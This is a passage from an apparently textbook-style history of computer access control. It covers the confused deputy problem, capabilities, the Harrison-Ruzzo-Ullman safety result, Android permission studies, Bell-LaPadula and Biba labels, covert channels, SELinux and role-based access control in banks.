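Jain and colleagues built a version of Linux that moved the setuid programs' rules into the kernel. They also split the password file into one file per user, so that Ann could change her password with her ordinary rights as its owner. The passwd program had needed setuid mainly because everyone's passwords were in one file. These changes affected 715 lines of the kernel and removed root's rights from a net 12,717 lines of code. The researchers checked 40 past attacks on setuid programs and found that none would have gained extra rights on their system. The largest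 slowdown they measured was 7.4 per cent.

Linux distributions have gradually removed the setuid bit from programs that don't need it. The security firm Synacktiv gives "ping" in Debian 13 as an example, but su, sudo and passwd still use the bit. University of Toronto's *"Copy Fail" Linux kernel LPE and container escape*, a notice about a kernel flaw found in 2026, advises administrators to check these programs for signs of an attack.

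### The confused deputy

The mail program was authorized to write to the password file, and Ann tricked it into using that authority for her. Hardy named this kind of problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). He based his account on events around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Its staff changed the compiler to record which language features customers used, in a file called STAT in the same directory.
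2. So that the compiler could write to STAT, they gave it a licence to write to any file in SYSX, whoever was running it.
3. SYSX also contained BILL, the file of customers' billing records.
4. The compiler let customers name a file for debugging output. One customer had learned the name of the billing file and entered it.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system agreed, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

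The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the licence from Tymshare. It needed the licence only for STAT and should have used the customer's authority for the debugging output. But it gave the operating system only a file name, and the operating system allowed the request if either source permitted it.

Hardy describes several possible repairs. The compiler could refuse to write debugging output to SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put it there. It could refuse only BILL, but somebody would then have to update the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Tymshare instead added a system call that let a program choose which of its two authorities to use. This would have protected BILL, but some programs needed more than two. As Tymshare added exceptions, the rule for opening a file grew to include fourteen "ands" and "ors".

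The same problem had arisen in Multics when Ann gave Ben's lookup program an address inside the salary data. Later Multics hardware solved it by checking the access against Ann's weaker ring. That method depends on rings having a strict order. Users have no such order, since Ann and Ben can each read files that the other can't. Even with an order, Tymshare's compiler would sometimes have needed to use the stronger authority to write to STAT.

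### Authority that travels with the request

Hardy proposed replacing file names with capabilities, each of which identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. Tymshare would give the compiler a capability for STAT, and each customer would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file. The compiler would use the first for statistics and the second for debugging output. A customer without a capability for BILL could not direct debugging output there, so the compiler would not need to check names.

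Unix file descriptors can work the same way. In *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, a separate program opens the debugging file and passes the descriptor to the compiler. Redirecting a program's output to a file works similarly, because the command interpreter opens the file with the user's own rights.

Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access lists and capabilities are fundamentally different, even though a row and a column of the matrix contain the same kind of information. Hardy's story shows one practical difference. When the compiler identifies a file by name, the operating system considers all the authority the compiler has, whereas a capability limits it to the authority for one file. The programmer could still use the wrong capability by mistake and write the debugging output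 over STAT, but not over BILL, because the compiler has no capability for BILL.

### Capability systems and the success of access lists

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capability lists in 1966 while working on time-sharing at MIT. The University of Cambridge built capabilities into the hardware of its CAP computer, which began working in 1976. Its designers wanted each part of a program to have access to exactly the data it needed. A memory segment on CAP could hold data or capabilities, but not both, so a program could not create a capability by writing numbers into a data segment.

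Hardy's company, Key Logic, later developed KeyKOS, in which programs accessed even directories through capabilities. The small kernel seL4, whose developers have mathematically proved that its code meets its specification, also controls access through capabilities. Capsicum and CHERI brought capabilities to existing software, but the main commercial operating systems kept using access lists for files.

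There is little direct evidence about why. Ritchie wrote in his patent that Lampson's general scheme, a 1969 design based on capabilities, was too complex to find wide acceptance. A simpler scheme needed as few as four bits per file. Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill up the storage, but he found that his systems were usually smaller than comparable ones with access lists, because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms. Both men had an interest in the matter, since Ritchie was patenting a simpler scheme and Hardy's company made a capability system.

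Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog that favours capabilities, blames some of the resistance to them on academic rivalries and on engineers' wariness of new ideas and dislike of criticism. Compatibility seems a stronger explanation. Most programs open files by name and expect the operating system to look up the user's rights, so moving to a pure capability system means changing those programs or imitating the old behaviour. Adding capabilities to an existing system is easier, but Hardy warned that some systems had combined the disadvantages of both methods. Access lists also make it easier for a manager to see who can read a file and to remove one person's access.

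### Why no general test for safety exists

Saltzer and Schroeder asked whether a user named O'Hara could ever gain access to file X. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) proved in *Protection in Operating Systems* that no algorithm can answer such questions for every protection system.

"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a protection system as an access matrix with a set of commands for changing it. Each command checks whether certain cells contain certain rights. If they do, it carries out a fixed series of steps, which can add or delete rights and create or destroy subjects and objects. For example, one command might check that Ben owns a file and then add "read" to Ann's cell for that file. The matrix is safe for a right if no sequence of commands can put that right in a cell that didn't already have it.

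By this definition, Ben's salary file is unsafe simply because Ben can share it. To get a useful answer, Harrison and colleagues remove Ben and anyone he trusts from the matrix, then ask whether the remaining subjects could spread the right.

The proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model that can carry out any computation by reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a subject, and the symbol in that cell by a right the subject holds over itself. An "own" right links each subject to the next, and another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and creating a subject lengthens the tape.

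A particular right appears in this matrix only if the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could test any protection system for safety could therefore also tell whether any given Turing machine will reach its final state, which mathematicians had already proved no algorithm can do.

Despite this result, one can still prove that a particular system is safe, or write an algorithm that decides safety for a restricted class of systems. Harrison and colleagues gave one for systems in which every command has only one step. Unix doesn't qualify, because it takes one step to create a file and another to record its owner. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in Harrison and colleagues' account of how hard this restricted problem is.

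If commands can't create subjects or objects, an algorithm can always find the answer, but it probably needs time that grows exponentially with the size of the matrix. The finite memory of real computers therefore helps only in theory. Simpler rules help more, and *Foundational Results*, a textbook chapter, notes that in the same year Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a system for which the time grows only in proportion to the system's size.

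Safety in this sense concerns only rights, so data can still leak. Even if Ann can never gain the right to read the salary file, Cara can copy its figures into the phone list, which Ann can read.

### Permissions that users grant

Phone owners make many of these decisions themselves. An Android app can't send text messages without permission, whatever its code does, but the owner who decides whether to grant that permission may not understand the request. In 2011, Android showed a list of permissions before installing an app, and the user had to accept all of them or cancel. Android 2.2 had 134 permissions.

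*Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) tested whether people noticed and understood these lists. The researchers surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements in apps. They also observed 25 people in the San Francisco area finding and installing a coupon app on their own phones. The researchers introduced themselves as computer science students and hid their interest in security until the end.

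In the survey, 17.5 per cent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. The observed share was almost the same. Of the 24 participants who had installed an app without help before, 4 looked at the permissions, 10 knew about them but didn't look, and 10 didn't know the screen listed them. With so few people, the true share who look could be from 5 to 37 per cent. Three participants said they used to read the lists but had stopped. About 90 per cent of apps showed such warnings, so people may have grown tired of them.

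The survey also asked each person what three randomly chosen permissions allowed. Only 8 of 302 people answered all three questions correctly, and the average score was 21 per cent. To be marked correct, an answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, though 53 per cent of answers included at least one correct option. Some of the wording was misleading. Android listed the permission to make phone calls under "Services that cost you money", and 32 per cent of people thought it let an app charge their credit card. Even the researchers discovered only after writing the camera question that any app could view and change the user's photos without permission.

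Five of the 25 participants did describe in detail a time when they cancelled an installation because of the permissions. The study had no control group that saw a different screen, so it can't show whether another design would have worked better.

Since Android 6.0, released in 2015, apps have requested the most sensitive permissions while running, usually when they first need something such as the camera. The user can refuse one permission and still use the app, or withdraw the permission later. Android grants many less sensitive permissions, including internet access, without asking the user. Android 10 let users limit an app's location access to times when they were using the app, and Android 11 added single-use permissions.

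Felt and colleagues also mentioned a proposal by Roesner and others to grant permission through actions that users already take. Android 13's photo picker works this way. If Ann wants to send a photo, the system displays her photos and gives the app access only to the ones she selects. Like a capability, her choice both identifies the photo and grants access to it.

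## Mandatory rules and control of information flow

Under the permissions described so far, known as discretionary access control, owners decide who may use their objects. But even careful owners can't prevent a program run by an authorized user from passing data to someone else. Suppose Ann writes a calendar program and offers it to Ben. While it shows Ben his appointments, it opens his salary file and copies the figures into a file of Ann's that everyone may write to. Ben is allowed to read the salaries and to write to Ann's file, so the kernel approves both requests. Ann gets the salaries even though she isn't on the salary file's access list.

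A Trojan horse is a program that does something useful while secretly getting around security controls. MacKenzie and Pottinger credit the term to Daniel Edwards, who represented the NSA on Anderson's panel. Paper documents had raised no such problem. Landwehr pointed out in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (1981) that a pencil can't disclose a document's contents without the knowing help of the person holding it. A program can disclose them without its user's knowledge, and it was usually written by someone else.

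Mandatory access control adds system-wide rules that even a file's owner must follow. Cryptosmith's *Observations on Multi-Level Security* gives the example of a file labelled "top secret", which its owner can't share with people cleared only for secret. The best-known rules come from Bell and LaPadula, two Mitre researchers who set out their approach in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) and developed it over the next three years with Air Force funding.

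### No reading up, no writing down

American military documents have one of four sensitivity levels: unclassified, confidential, secret or top secret. Some also belong to compartments, such as "nuclear", which require an extra clearance. A label combines the two. One label dominates another if its sensitivity is at least as high and it includes all of the other's compartments. If *a* and *b* are sensitivities, and *C* and *D* are sets of compartments, then:

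(*a*, *C*) ≥ (*b*, *D*) exactly when *a* ≥ *b* and *C* ⊇ *D*

So "secret, nuclear" dominates "confidential", but neither "secret, nuclear" nor "secret, NATO" dominates the other.

In the Bell-LaPadula model, every object has a label, L(*o*). Every subject has a clearance and a current level, L(*s*), which can't exceed the clearance. Two rules apply:

- **No reading up** (the "simple security property"): *s* may read *o* only if L(*s*) ≥ L(*o*).
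- **No writing down** (the "star property"): *s* may write to *o* only if L(*o*) ≥ L(*s*).

A program that both reads and writes an object must therefore run at the same level as that object. Ordinary permissions still apply, so a request must pass both sets of checks.

To see how the rules stop Ann's calendar, suppose the salary file is secret, Ben has a secret clearance, and Ann and her file are unclassified.

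1. Ben logs in at secret and starts the calendar, so its process runs at secret.
2. The calendar asks to read the salaries. The levels are equal, so the kernel allows it.
3. The calendar asks to write to Ann's file. Unclassified doesn't dominate secret, so the kernel refuses.
4. The calendar creates a new file and puts the salaries there. The new file has to be at least secret, so Ann can't read it.

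If Ben logs in at unclassified instead, the calendar can write to Ann's file but can't read the salaries. The kernel doesn't have to determine whether the calendar is trustworthy in either case.

ADEPT-50, an earlier time-sharing system from the late 1960s, shows why both rules are necessary. It stopped users from reading above their clearance and gave each new file the highest classification level the job had read so far. But a job could still write to an existing unclassified file, and Landwehr notes that a Trojan horse could copy secrets there.

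Bell and LaPadula also proved a "Basic Security Theorem": if a system starts in a state that obeys the rules, and every change of state preserves them, the system will always obey them. A designer can therefore check each operation separately instead of every possible sequence. John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory showed that a system can meet these conditions and still be insecure. His example, "System Z", responds to any request by giving every subject and object the lowest label. Every state obeys both rules because all the labels are the same, but anyone can read everything.

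A further rule, the tranquility principle, would exclude System Z by forbidding changes to the label of an object in use. Landwehr describes Bell and LaPadula as adopting this principle. McLean (1987) replied that their Multics version of the model never mentions it and includes an operation that violates it. Either way, the two main rules protect secrets only if something also controls who may change the labels.

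### Biba's reversed rules

The Bell-LaPadula rules protect secrecy but not accuracy. An unclassified program may add false figures to a top secret file, because that counts as writing up. In the mid-1970s Kenneth Biba, also at Mitre, proposed a second set of labels for integrity, based on how much damage an unauthorised change could do. His "strict integrity" policy reverses the Bell-LaPadula rules, so a program may not read data with a lower integrity label or write to data with a higher one.

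| | Secrecy (Bell-LaPadula) | Integrity (Biba) |
|---|---|---|
| A subject may read | its own level and below | its own level and above |
| A subject may write to | its own level and above | its own level and below |
| The rules prevent | secrets flowing down | unreliable data flowing up |

Suppose Ben's payroll program has high integrity and a file he has downloaded has low integrity. A program in the download can't alter the payroll, and the payroll program can't read the download, so false data in it can't affect the program. Unfortunately, the payroll program also can't read the timesheets that staff type in unless something checks them and raises their level. David Bonyun, a contemporary of Biba, expected strict integrity to be too restrictive to be useful. Biba also described a looser policy that lets a program read less reliable data but then lowers the program's level to match.

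Landwehr found that there was little practical experience with integrity labels as of 1981. Two security kernel projects planned to use just three integrity levels, for administrators, operators and users, and it was unclear how they would assign those levels to the many objects in a system.

### Denning's lattice

In 1976, Dorothy Denning replaced the separate rules for reading and writing with the single requirement that information flow only from a label to one that dominates it. *Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) treats her axioms as the theoretical foundation for this family of models.

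Labels of this kind form a lattice, so any two have a lowest label that dominates both. Mixed data gets that label. A report that draws on a "secret, nuclear" file and a "confidential, NATO" file must be labeled "secret, nuclear, NATO".

Denning's approach also applies to individual variables inside a program. Suppose *x* is a secret yes-or-no value, and *y* is a public variable that starts at 0. The statement "if *x* then *y* := 1" never copies *x*, but anyone who sees *y* afterwards knows what *x* was. Even if *x* is false and the assignment never runs, *y* reveals this by staying at 0. Denning called this an implicit flow. A compiler can prevent it by rejecting the program unless the label of *y* dominates the label of *x*.

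Such a compiler also rejects some harmless programs. A program that multiplies a secret number by zero and stores the result in a public variable reveals nothing, but a check based only on labels still finds a forbidden flow. Even so, researchers have returned to the method, most recently for language models.

### Programs that have to break the rules

The star property causes a problem for the print spooler, the program that manages a shared printer. The spooler has to run at top secret to read top secret documents, so it can't write to the secret, confidential and unclassified queues.

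The designers could provide a separate spooler and set of queues for each level, but they usually exempted the spooler from the mandatory rules as a trusted subject. This again places trust in an application, though one that evaluators can examine.

Mitre's researchers soon called the star property "overly simple" when they tried to apply the model to a small kernel. Landwehr's main objection was that the model blocked many safe operations. Designers had to either accept severe limits on what a system could do or rely heavily on trusted programs, and the model gave little guidance on which programs deserved trust. Lipner (2015) describes the same dilemma in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*. Systems were unusable without exceptions, but the exceptions undermined the model.

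### Covert channels and the confinement problem

A Trojan horse can also send information without writing to any file. MacKenzie and Pottinger's example uses the lock that stops one program from changing a file while another is reading it. Suppose a Trojan horse runs at top secret, a cooperating program runs at unclassified, and both can open the same unclassified file.

The Trojan horse sends a 1 by opening the file for reading, which the rules allow, and a 0 by leaving the file alone. At agreed moments, the accomplice tries to write to the file and records a 1 if the system refuses or a 0 if the write succeeds. At ten attempts a second, the pair could transfer a 256-bit encryption key in about 26 seconds.

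Other covert channels depend on timing. If only two programs are running, one can keep the processor busy until a chosen time, and the other can receive the message by reading the clock when its turn comes. Other users' programs add noise, so the pair may need to repeat or encode the message. A refused request can also reveal information. An unclassified program that tries to create a file called "invasion" may get an error because a secret file of that name already exists.

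In 1973 Butler Lampson described the confinement problem, in which a customer gives private data to someone else's program and wants to be sure that the program can't pass it on. Controlling the program's files isn't enough, because it could hide information in its legitimate output, such as the amount on the customer's bill, or in its effect on the rest of the machine.

To leak information, a sender only has to affect something a receiver can observe. Programs on a shared computer compete for its processor, memory and disks, so each one affects how quickly the others run. Giving each security level its own share of these resources would close many channels, but it would waste much of the capacity time-sharing was meant to use. Developers in the 1970s found that closing the channels often slowed the system badly for legitimate users. One influential project, a security kernel for IBM's System/370,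 settled for limiting them to "acceptable bandwidths".

MacKenzie and Pottinger also cite Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's proof as showing that the confinement problem has no general solution. But that proof concerns whether access rights can spread, and does not directly cover locks or clocks. The drawbacks of giving up sharing better explain why covert channels persist.

In the 1980s Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer of the research institute SRI proposed a stricter definition of security that covers covert channels. Under this definition, called "noninterference", nothing one group of users does may affect what another group can see. Honeywell used it in a system called LOCK. Critics objected that the definition worsened the conflict between security and usefulness.

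### Labels that creep upward

Because mixed data takes the highest label of its sources, labels tend to rise. On ADEPT-50, a job's level could never fall during a session. If Ben read a secret report and then wrote a note about lunch in the same session, the note became secret too. Someone would then have to downgrade the note before Ann could read it. Landwehr warned that routine overclassification leads to routine downgrading, which makes a mistaken or deliberate release of real secrets harder to notice.

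The same effect can occur with access lists. Researchers designing a secure database for Multics considered restricting each new file to people who were allowed to read all of its sources. They advised against it because, after a few sources, often only the person who wrote the file could still read it.

Labels can also be too low. Landwehr imagines a picture of the Statue of Liberty and a caption reading "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". Each could be unclassified by itself, but together they might be top secret. A rule that gives a combination the highest label of its parts would leave this one unclassified.

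Lowering a label, or declassification, requires judgement about what the data means. A computer can delete every use of a code name faster and more reliably than a clerk can, but determining whether the remaining text still reveals the secret is much harder for it.

### The Military Message Experiment

These difficulties arose together in an experiment with electronic mail at the US Pacific Command's headquarters in Hawaii from May 1977 to September 1979. The Navy and ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, wanted to know whether officers could handle military messages on a computer that enforced classification rules. *Military Message Experiment* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) reported the results for the Naval Research Laboratory.

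*User Interface Multilevel Security Issues in a Transaction-Oriented Data Base Management System* (Ames, 1976) describes an officer who searches all his messages for a particular word. The search has to run at his highest level, so the list of results gets that level too. To edit an unclassified message on the list, he has to give its number to a process at the unclassified level. That passes information to a lower level, and a malicious program could hide secrets in its choice of numbers. Ames knew of no way to eliminate this and argued for a limited right to write to lower levels.

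An early strict design also prevented the mail program from filling in the addresses and subject of a reply if the reply had a lower classification than the original message. Users made clear they would not accept this, so the developers of SIGMA, the mail program chosen for the experiment, added a trusted process that could move information to a lower classification under controlled conditions.

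SIGMA divided the screen into windows, each with its own security level. Lights on the terminal showed the level of the current window and the highest level on display. Before the trusted process wrote information to a lower level, the user had to press a special key to confirm. SIGMA ran on an ordinary operating system, TENEX, so the experiment tested how the rules affected users, not whether the software could resist an attack.

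Most users did not find the controls overly restrictive, and Wilson and colleagues judged them tolerable. But interviews showed that few users understood the security model, and many considered the confirmations an unnecessary bother. Many of the officers originally trained had moved on, and everyone worked in a top secret area where they rarely had to think about visitors without clearances. Users also trusted the computer completely to protect classified material.

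Lipner's account is much harsher. He writes that the experiment showed a system based on the model to be "almost unusable" and difficult to use securely. The first criticism fits the strict design, which users rejected before the trial, but not the relaxed version, which officers used for more than two years. His point about secure use is stronger, because having users press a key to confirm gives little protection if they don't know what the confirmation is for. Android users who accepted lists of permissions without reading them did much the same.

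The experience led the Naval Research Laboratory to define security in terms of the application instead of the operating system. *A Security Model for Military Message Systems* (Landwehr, Heitmeyer and McLean, 1984) set out rules for messages and the people who handle them, including rules that based access on a user's role. The researchers wanted users to be able to understand the rules, but nobody built a trustworthy system to test whether they could.

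### SELinux and rules based on types

Mandatory levels found some use. In the 1970s the Air Force Data Service Center in the Pentagon bought a version of Multics that enforced the Mitre model, so that programmers with secret clearances could share a machine holding top secret data. According to Lipner, informal reports suggest that the controls were useful there. The Orange Book, the US government's evaluation criteria, required mandatory rules in its higher classes, and officials expected businesses to want them too. By 1990 it was evident that businesses did not, since they had no system of clearances, and banks worried more about people altering records than about people reading them.

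Mandatory rules spread more widely once they stopped depending on levels. In 1985 Earl Boebert and Richard Kain, working on a secure computer at Honeywell, proposed type enforcement. Every process and object has a type, and no type ranks above another. A central policy lists which types of process may do what to which types of object, and the system refuses anything that isn't on the list.

The policy can allow the print spooler to read submitted documents and write to the printer queues, and give it no other access. The spooler therefore needs no exemption, although its code still has to put each document in the right queue. The policy can also require all documents to pass through a program that stamps them with their classification, by allowing user programs to write only to the stamping program's input and only the stamping program to write to the printer's. Levels can't express this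 requirement, because if information may flow from one level to a second and from the second to a third, it may also flow directly from the first to the third.

The NSA released SELinux, which brought type enforcement to Linux, in December 2000. Linux developers included it in version 2.6 of the kernel in 2003, and Red Hat turned it on by default in its main commercial version in 2005. Android 4.3, released in 2013, included SELinux but only recorded violations. Later that year Android 4.4 began enforcing the rules for a few important system programs, and in 2014 Android 5.0 extended enforcement to all processes.

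SELinux is particularly useful for programs that run as root, because it limits even them to what their type allows. For example, the Android program that manages disks runs as root, but the policy can stop it from reading an app's private messages. However, SELinux is part of the kernel, so an attacker who controls the kernel can switch it off.

Since 2014, Android has put SELinux's type rules on billions of phones. Lipner wrote that, as of that year, Red Hat's version of SELinux did not seem to be widely used outside specialised national security work, which may be true of its optional military levels. Windows has had a simple form of mandatory integrity since Vista in 2007. By default it stops a low-integrity program, such as a browser process handling web pages, from changing the user's ordinary files, but not from reading them.

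A real policy built from type rules has thousands of them, and someone has to update it when programs change. The rules also control each access separately and don't track where the data goes afterwards. If one type of program may write to a file and another may read it, information can pass from the first to the second, so an auditor has to trace chains of such permissions to find out where a secret could end up.

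Most SELinux policies are designed to limit the damage from a compromised system program, not to keep one user's secrets from another. Red Hat's default policy places few restrictions on the programs that people start after logging in, so Ann's calendar program could still copy Ben's salary data into her file.

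## Role-based access control

Role-based access control (RBAC) grants permissions to roles, such as "teller", and grants roles to people. This suits a bank, where tellers need the rights that go with the job and should lose them when they change jobs. A bank has little use for classification levels such as secret and top secret. It also can't let tellers decide who else may change a customer's balance, because the records belong to the bank.

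Banks controlled access to transactions long before anyone wrote down a general model. Marshall's *A Financial Institution's Legacy Mainframe Access Control System* describes a system that TD Bank in Canada used for over 20 years.

### Clark and Wilson's commercial policy

In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that commercial security, unlike military security, is mainly about preventing fraud and error in records. They turned two defences that bookkeepers already used into rules for computers.

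One mechanism in Clark and Wilson's model is the well-formed transaction, which lets users change protected data only through certified programs. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, a clerk who takes £500 out of one account has to enter £500 somewhere else so the books still balance. If the clerk could open the ledger in a text editor, they could change one entry and leave the other alone. The system keeps a list of triples, each naming a user, a program, and the data that the user may change with it.

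The other defence is separation of duties. A company can assign a different person to each step of a purchase: placing the order, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising the payment. An employee who wants to pay a fictitious supplier then needs accomplices. Clark and Wilson applied this idea to software, so that whoever certifies a program may not run it on the company's real data.

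Their paper led to a workshop that October. The workshop's sponsors included the National Computer Security Center, which ran the Orange Book evaluations, according to the *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. The report is from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency.

Because the triples name individual users, a bank with 400 tellers needs 400 versions of each one.

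### From users to roles

Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992), in *Role-Based Access Controls*, put the job in place of the person. Both worked at NIST, and they thought businesses had wrongly accepted the Orange Book's owner-controlled permissions as adequate. In their model, a role is a set of transactions, and a transaction is a program together with the data it uses. Three rules apply:

1. A user can run a transaction only with an active role.
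2. The user must be authorised for that role.
3. The role must be authorised for that transaction.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn use a banking example to explain why read and write permissions are too crude. A teller who records a deposit and a supervisor who corrects a mistake both read and write the same fields in the same two files. The two tasks differ only in the program used and what it writes in the log. A role can allow the deposit and forbid the correction, which Unix permissions can't do.

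Under RBAC, users can't pass their permissions to others. A doctor may prescribe medicine but can't give a nurse the right to do so. Ferraiolo and Kuhn therefore called RBAC a form of mandatory access control. *Database Security* (2010), a historical survey, classes it as discretionary. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) gives the more useful answer that it depends on who may change the roles. Access control is mandatory for everyone else if only a security officer can change them, but discretionary if each department's staff can add members and permissions as they like.

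### The formal model

Sandhu and colleagues defined a family of four models because products that claimed to support roles differed widely. RBAC0 is the minimum for a system that supports roles. RBAC1 adds role hierarchies, RBAC2 adds constraints such as separation of duties, and RBAC3 includes both.

RBAC0 has a set of users *U*, a set of roles *R*, a set of permissions *P* and a set of sessions *S*. A session is one user's period of work with some chosen roles switched on. Two relations and two functions connect these sets:

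- **User assignment**, *UA* ⊆ *U* × *R*, records which users have which roles.
- **Permission assignment**, *PA* ⊆ *P* × *R*, records which permissions belong to which roles.
- *user*(*s*) is the one user to whom session *s* belongs.
- *roles*(*s*) is the set of roles active in *s*, all of which *UA* must assign to that user.

A session has permission *p* exactly when (*p*, *r*) ∈ *PA* for some active role *r*. Users get permissions only through roles. A user with a powerful role can leave it inactive until a task requires it, and a doctored program that runs in the meantime can't use that role's permissions.

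In a hierarchy, *r* ≥ *q* means that role *r* is senior to role *q* and inherits *q*'s permissions. If "head teller" is senior to "teller", a head teller can do everything a teller can, and the bank doesn't have to list those permissions twice. A user may also activate any role junior to one they hold.

Inheritance can give a senior role more permissions than it should have. Franqueira and Wieringa (2012), in *Role-Based Access Control in Retrospect*, give the example of a project manager who ranks above the programmers but lacks the skill to change live software safely, and so should not inherit their right to do it. Sandhu and colleagues address this by putting such permissions in a private role that the programmers hold and the manager's role doesn't inherit.

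In 2004 the American National Standards Institute adopted a standard that combined the two lines of work, according to NIST's *Role Based Access Control RBAC*. The standard has a core and optional parts for role hierarchies and for static and dynamic separation of duties. A revised version followed in 2012.

### A bank with 500 employees

Suppose a bank has three jobs and each employee does one of them. An administrator can create a role for each job, give each role its permissions, and assign each employee one role, instead of granting every permission separately to every person who needs it.

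| Job | Staff | Permissions needed | Assignments without roles | Assignments with roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teller | 400 | 20 | 8,000 | 420 |
| Loan officer | 80 | 35 | 2,800 | 115 |
| Accountant | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 70 |
| Total | 500 | | 11,800 | 605 |

For a job with *u* staff and *p* permissions, roles replace *u* × *p* assignments with *u* + *p*. Later changes also take fewer steps. To let all 400 tellers use a new program, the administrator makes one assignment instead of 400. If a teller becomes a loan officer and the two jobs have no permissions in common, the administrator swaps one role for another instead of removing 20 permissions and adding 35.

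### Roles and groups

The bank could save nearly as many assignments by putting its tellers in a Unix group. Sandhu and colleagues distinguish roles from groups by how easily an administrator can list their permissions and by who controls them. Unix lists a group's members in one or two files, but to learn what the group can do, an administrator has to search the permissions of every file, as with any access list. The files' owners can also change the group's permissions without asking anyone. A role's members and permissions should be about equally easy to list, and only a few people should control either.

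By this test, many products that claim to offer roles offer only groups. Even the 2004 standard requires only that administrators can look up a role's members and a user's roles, and makes it optional to let them look up a role's permissions.

### A payment that needs two people

Suppose the bank has a "payment clerk" role, which can create payments, and an "approver" role, which can approve them. Ann is a clerk and Ben is an approver. Ann creates payment 731, for £8,000, and then tries to approve it. None of her roles includes that permission, so the system refuses, and the payment stays pending until Ben approves it.

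This works only while nobody gives Ann the second role. Static separation of duties guards against that mistake. The administrator declares a set of conflicting roles *M* and a limit *n*, and the system rejects any assignment that would give one user *n* or more roles from *M*. Here *M* contains "payment clerk" and "approver", and *n* is 2, so the system rejects any attempt to make Ann an approver as well.

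In a small branch this may be too strict, because nobody can approve payments while Ben is on holiday. Dynamic separation lets Ann hold both roles but limits how she uses them. In the standard's version, she can't have both roles active in the same session. But she can create payment 731 as a clerk, log out, log in as an approver and approve it, without breaking the rule in either session.

Ferraiolo and Kuhn had described a stronger version, under which someone may create some payments and approve others, but never approve their own. To enforce this for payment 731, the system has to check both that the approver has the right role and that the approver did not create the payment. The payment record shows who created it, so in practice the payment application usually has to make the second check. Sandhu and colleagues considered control over sequences of steps to be outside RBAC.

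No version of separation of duties works if one person has two accounts, because the system treats Ann's second account as a different person. Nor does any version stop Ann and Ben from cooperating. A role hierarchy can also defeat separation. If "branch manager" is senior to both roles, the manager inherits the rights to create a payment and to approve it. Sandhu and colleagues let each organisation decide whether that is acceptable.

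### Too many roles

Roles reduce the administrator's work in the bank example because many people need identical permissions. A role with only one member adds work, because the administrator makes *p* + 1 assignments instead of *p*.

Franqueira and Wieringa describe how organisations end up with such roles. A teller on probation may have fewer rights than other tellers, and tellers in different cities may have different rights. Doctors should see only their own patients' records, so a hospital that relies purely on roles needs a separate role for each doctor. In extreme cases an organisation can have more roles than users, a problem known as role explosion.

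Large organisations can avoid this. NIST cites a European bank with over 50,000 employees and 1,400 branches that needed approximately 1,300 roles. The bank had about one role for every 38 employees and fewer than one per branch, so not every branch can have had its own role. One bank can't show what is typical, though, and Schaad, Moffett and Jacob remarked in *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* that researchers had done little to describe the role systems of large organisations.

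Some administrators keep the number of roles manageable by making roles broader than necessary, which gives people permissions their jobs don't require. Evolveum's *Role Explosion*, part of the documentation for an identity-management product, describes this as giving up on least privilege.

### Rights that depend on circumstances

Attribute-based access control uses rules that compare facts about the user, the object and the situation. A bank's rule could allow access to an account if the user's job is "teller", the user's branch matches the account's, and the time falls within the user's shift. A hospital could replace 300 single-doctor roles with one rule that the user must be the doctor named in the patient's record.

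Attribute-based rules make it harder for an auditor to determine who can open a particular account. With roles, the auditor can look up which roles have the permission and who holds them, but an attribute-based rule has to be evaluated for every employee, and the result may change when a shift ends. Anyone who can edit an attribute can also change who has access. For example, a clerk who can alter the "doctor" field in a patient's record can let any doctor read it.

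An organisation can combine the two methods by using roles to set the maximum permissions a person can have and attributes to narrow them. Vendors were slow to support this. *Database Security* found that no database vendor offered roles with time limits during the period it covered.

Emergencies are harder for both methods, since an unconscious patient may arrive before any doctor has been assigned to the case. Franqueira and Wieringa point out that RBAC can only allow or refuse a request, and that it depends on administrators knowing in advance who will need what. Many hospitals therefore have a "break-glass" procedure that lets a doctor override a refusal. The hospital records the access and reviews it afterwards.

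### People who keep old roles

When Ann moves from payments to lending, an administrator can remove her old role in one step, but someone has to remember to do it, and Ann has no reason to remind them. If nobody removes it, she keeps her old permissions. In *Economic Analysis of Role-Based Access Control*, O'Connor and Loomis (2010) call this permission drift and warn that it can leave someone with a "toxic combination" of permissions. They illustrate the danger of such combinations with the French bank Société Générale, where a trader's permissions together allowed him to create fictitious trades and the bank lost €4.9 billion.

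Static separation of duties catches some leftover roles. If Ann moves from payment clerk to approver instead, the software won't assign her the new role until somebody removes the old one. It doesn't catch old roles that nobody has declared to conflict with the new ones.

### The 2010 economic study

NIST commissioned the study from O'Connor and Loomis, who worked at the research institute RTI International. They interviewed specialists, then surveyed managers of access control between July and September 2010. More than 150 organisations gave usable answers. These organisations and those of the interviewees employed about 2 million people, 4.5 per cent of the workforce of US organisations with more than 500 employees in the industries covered.

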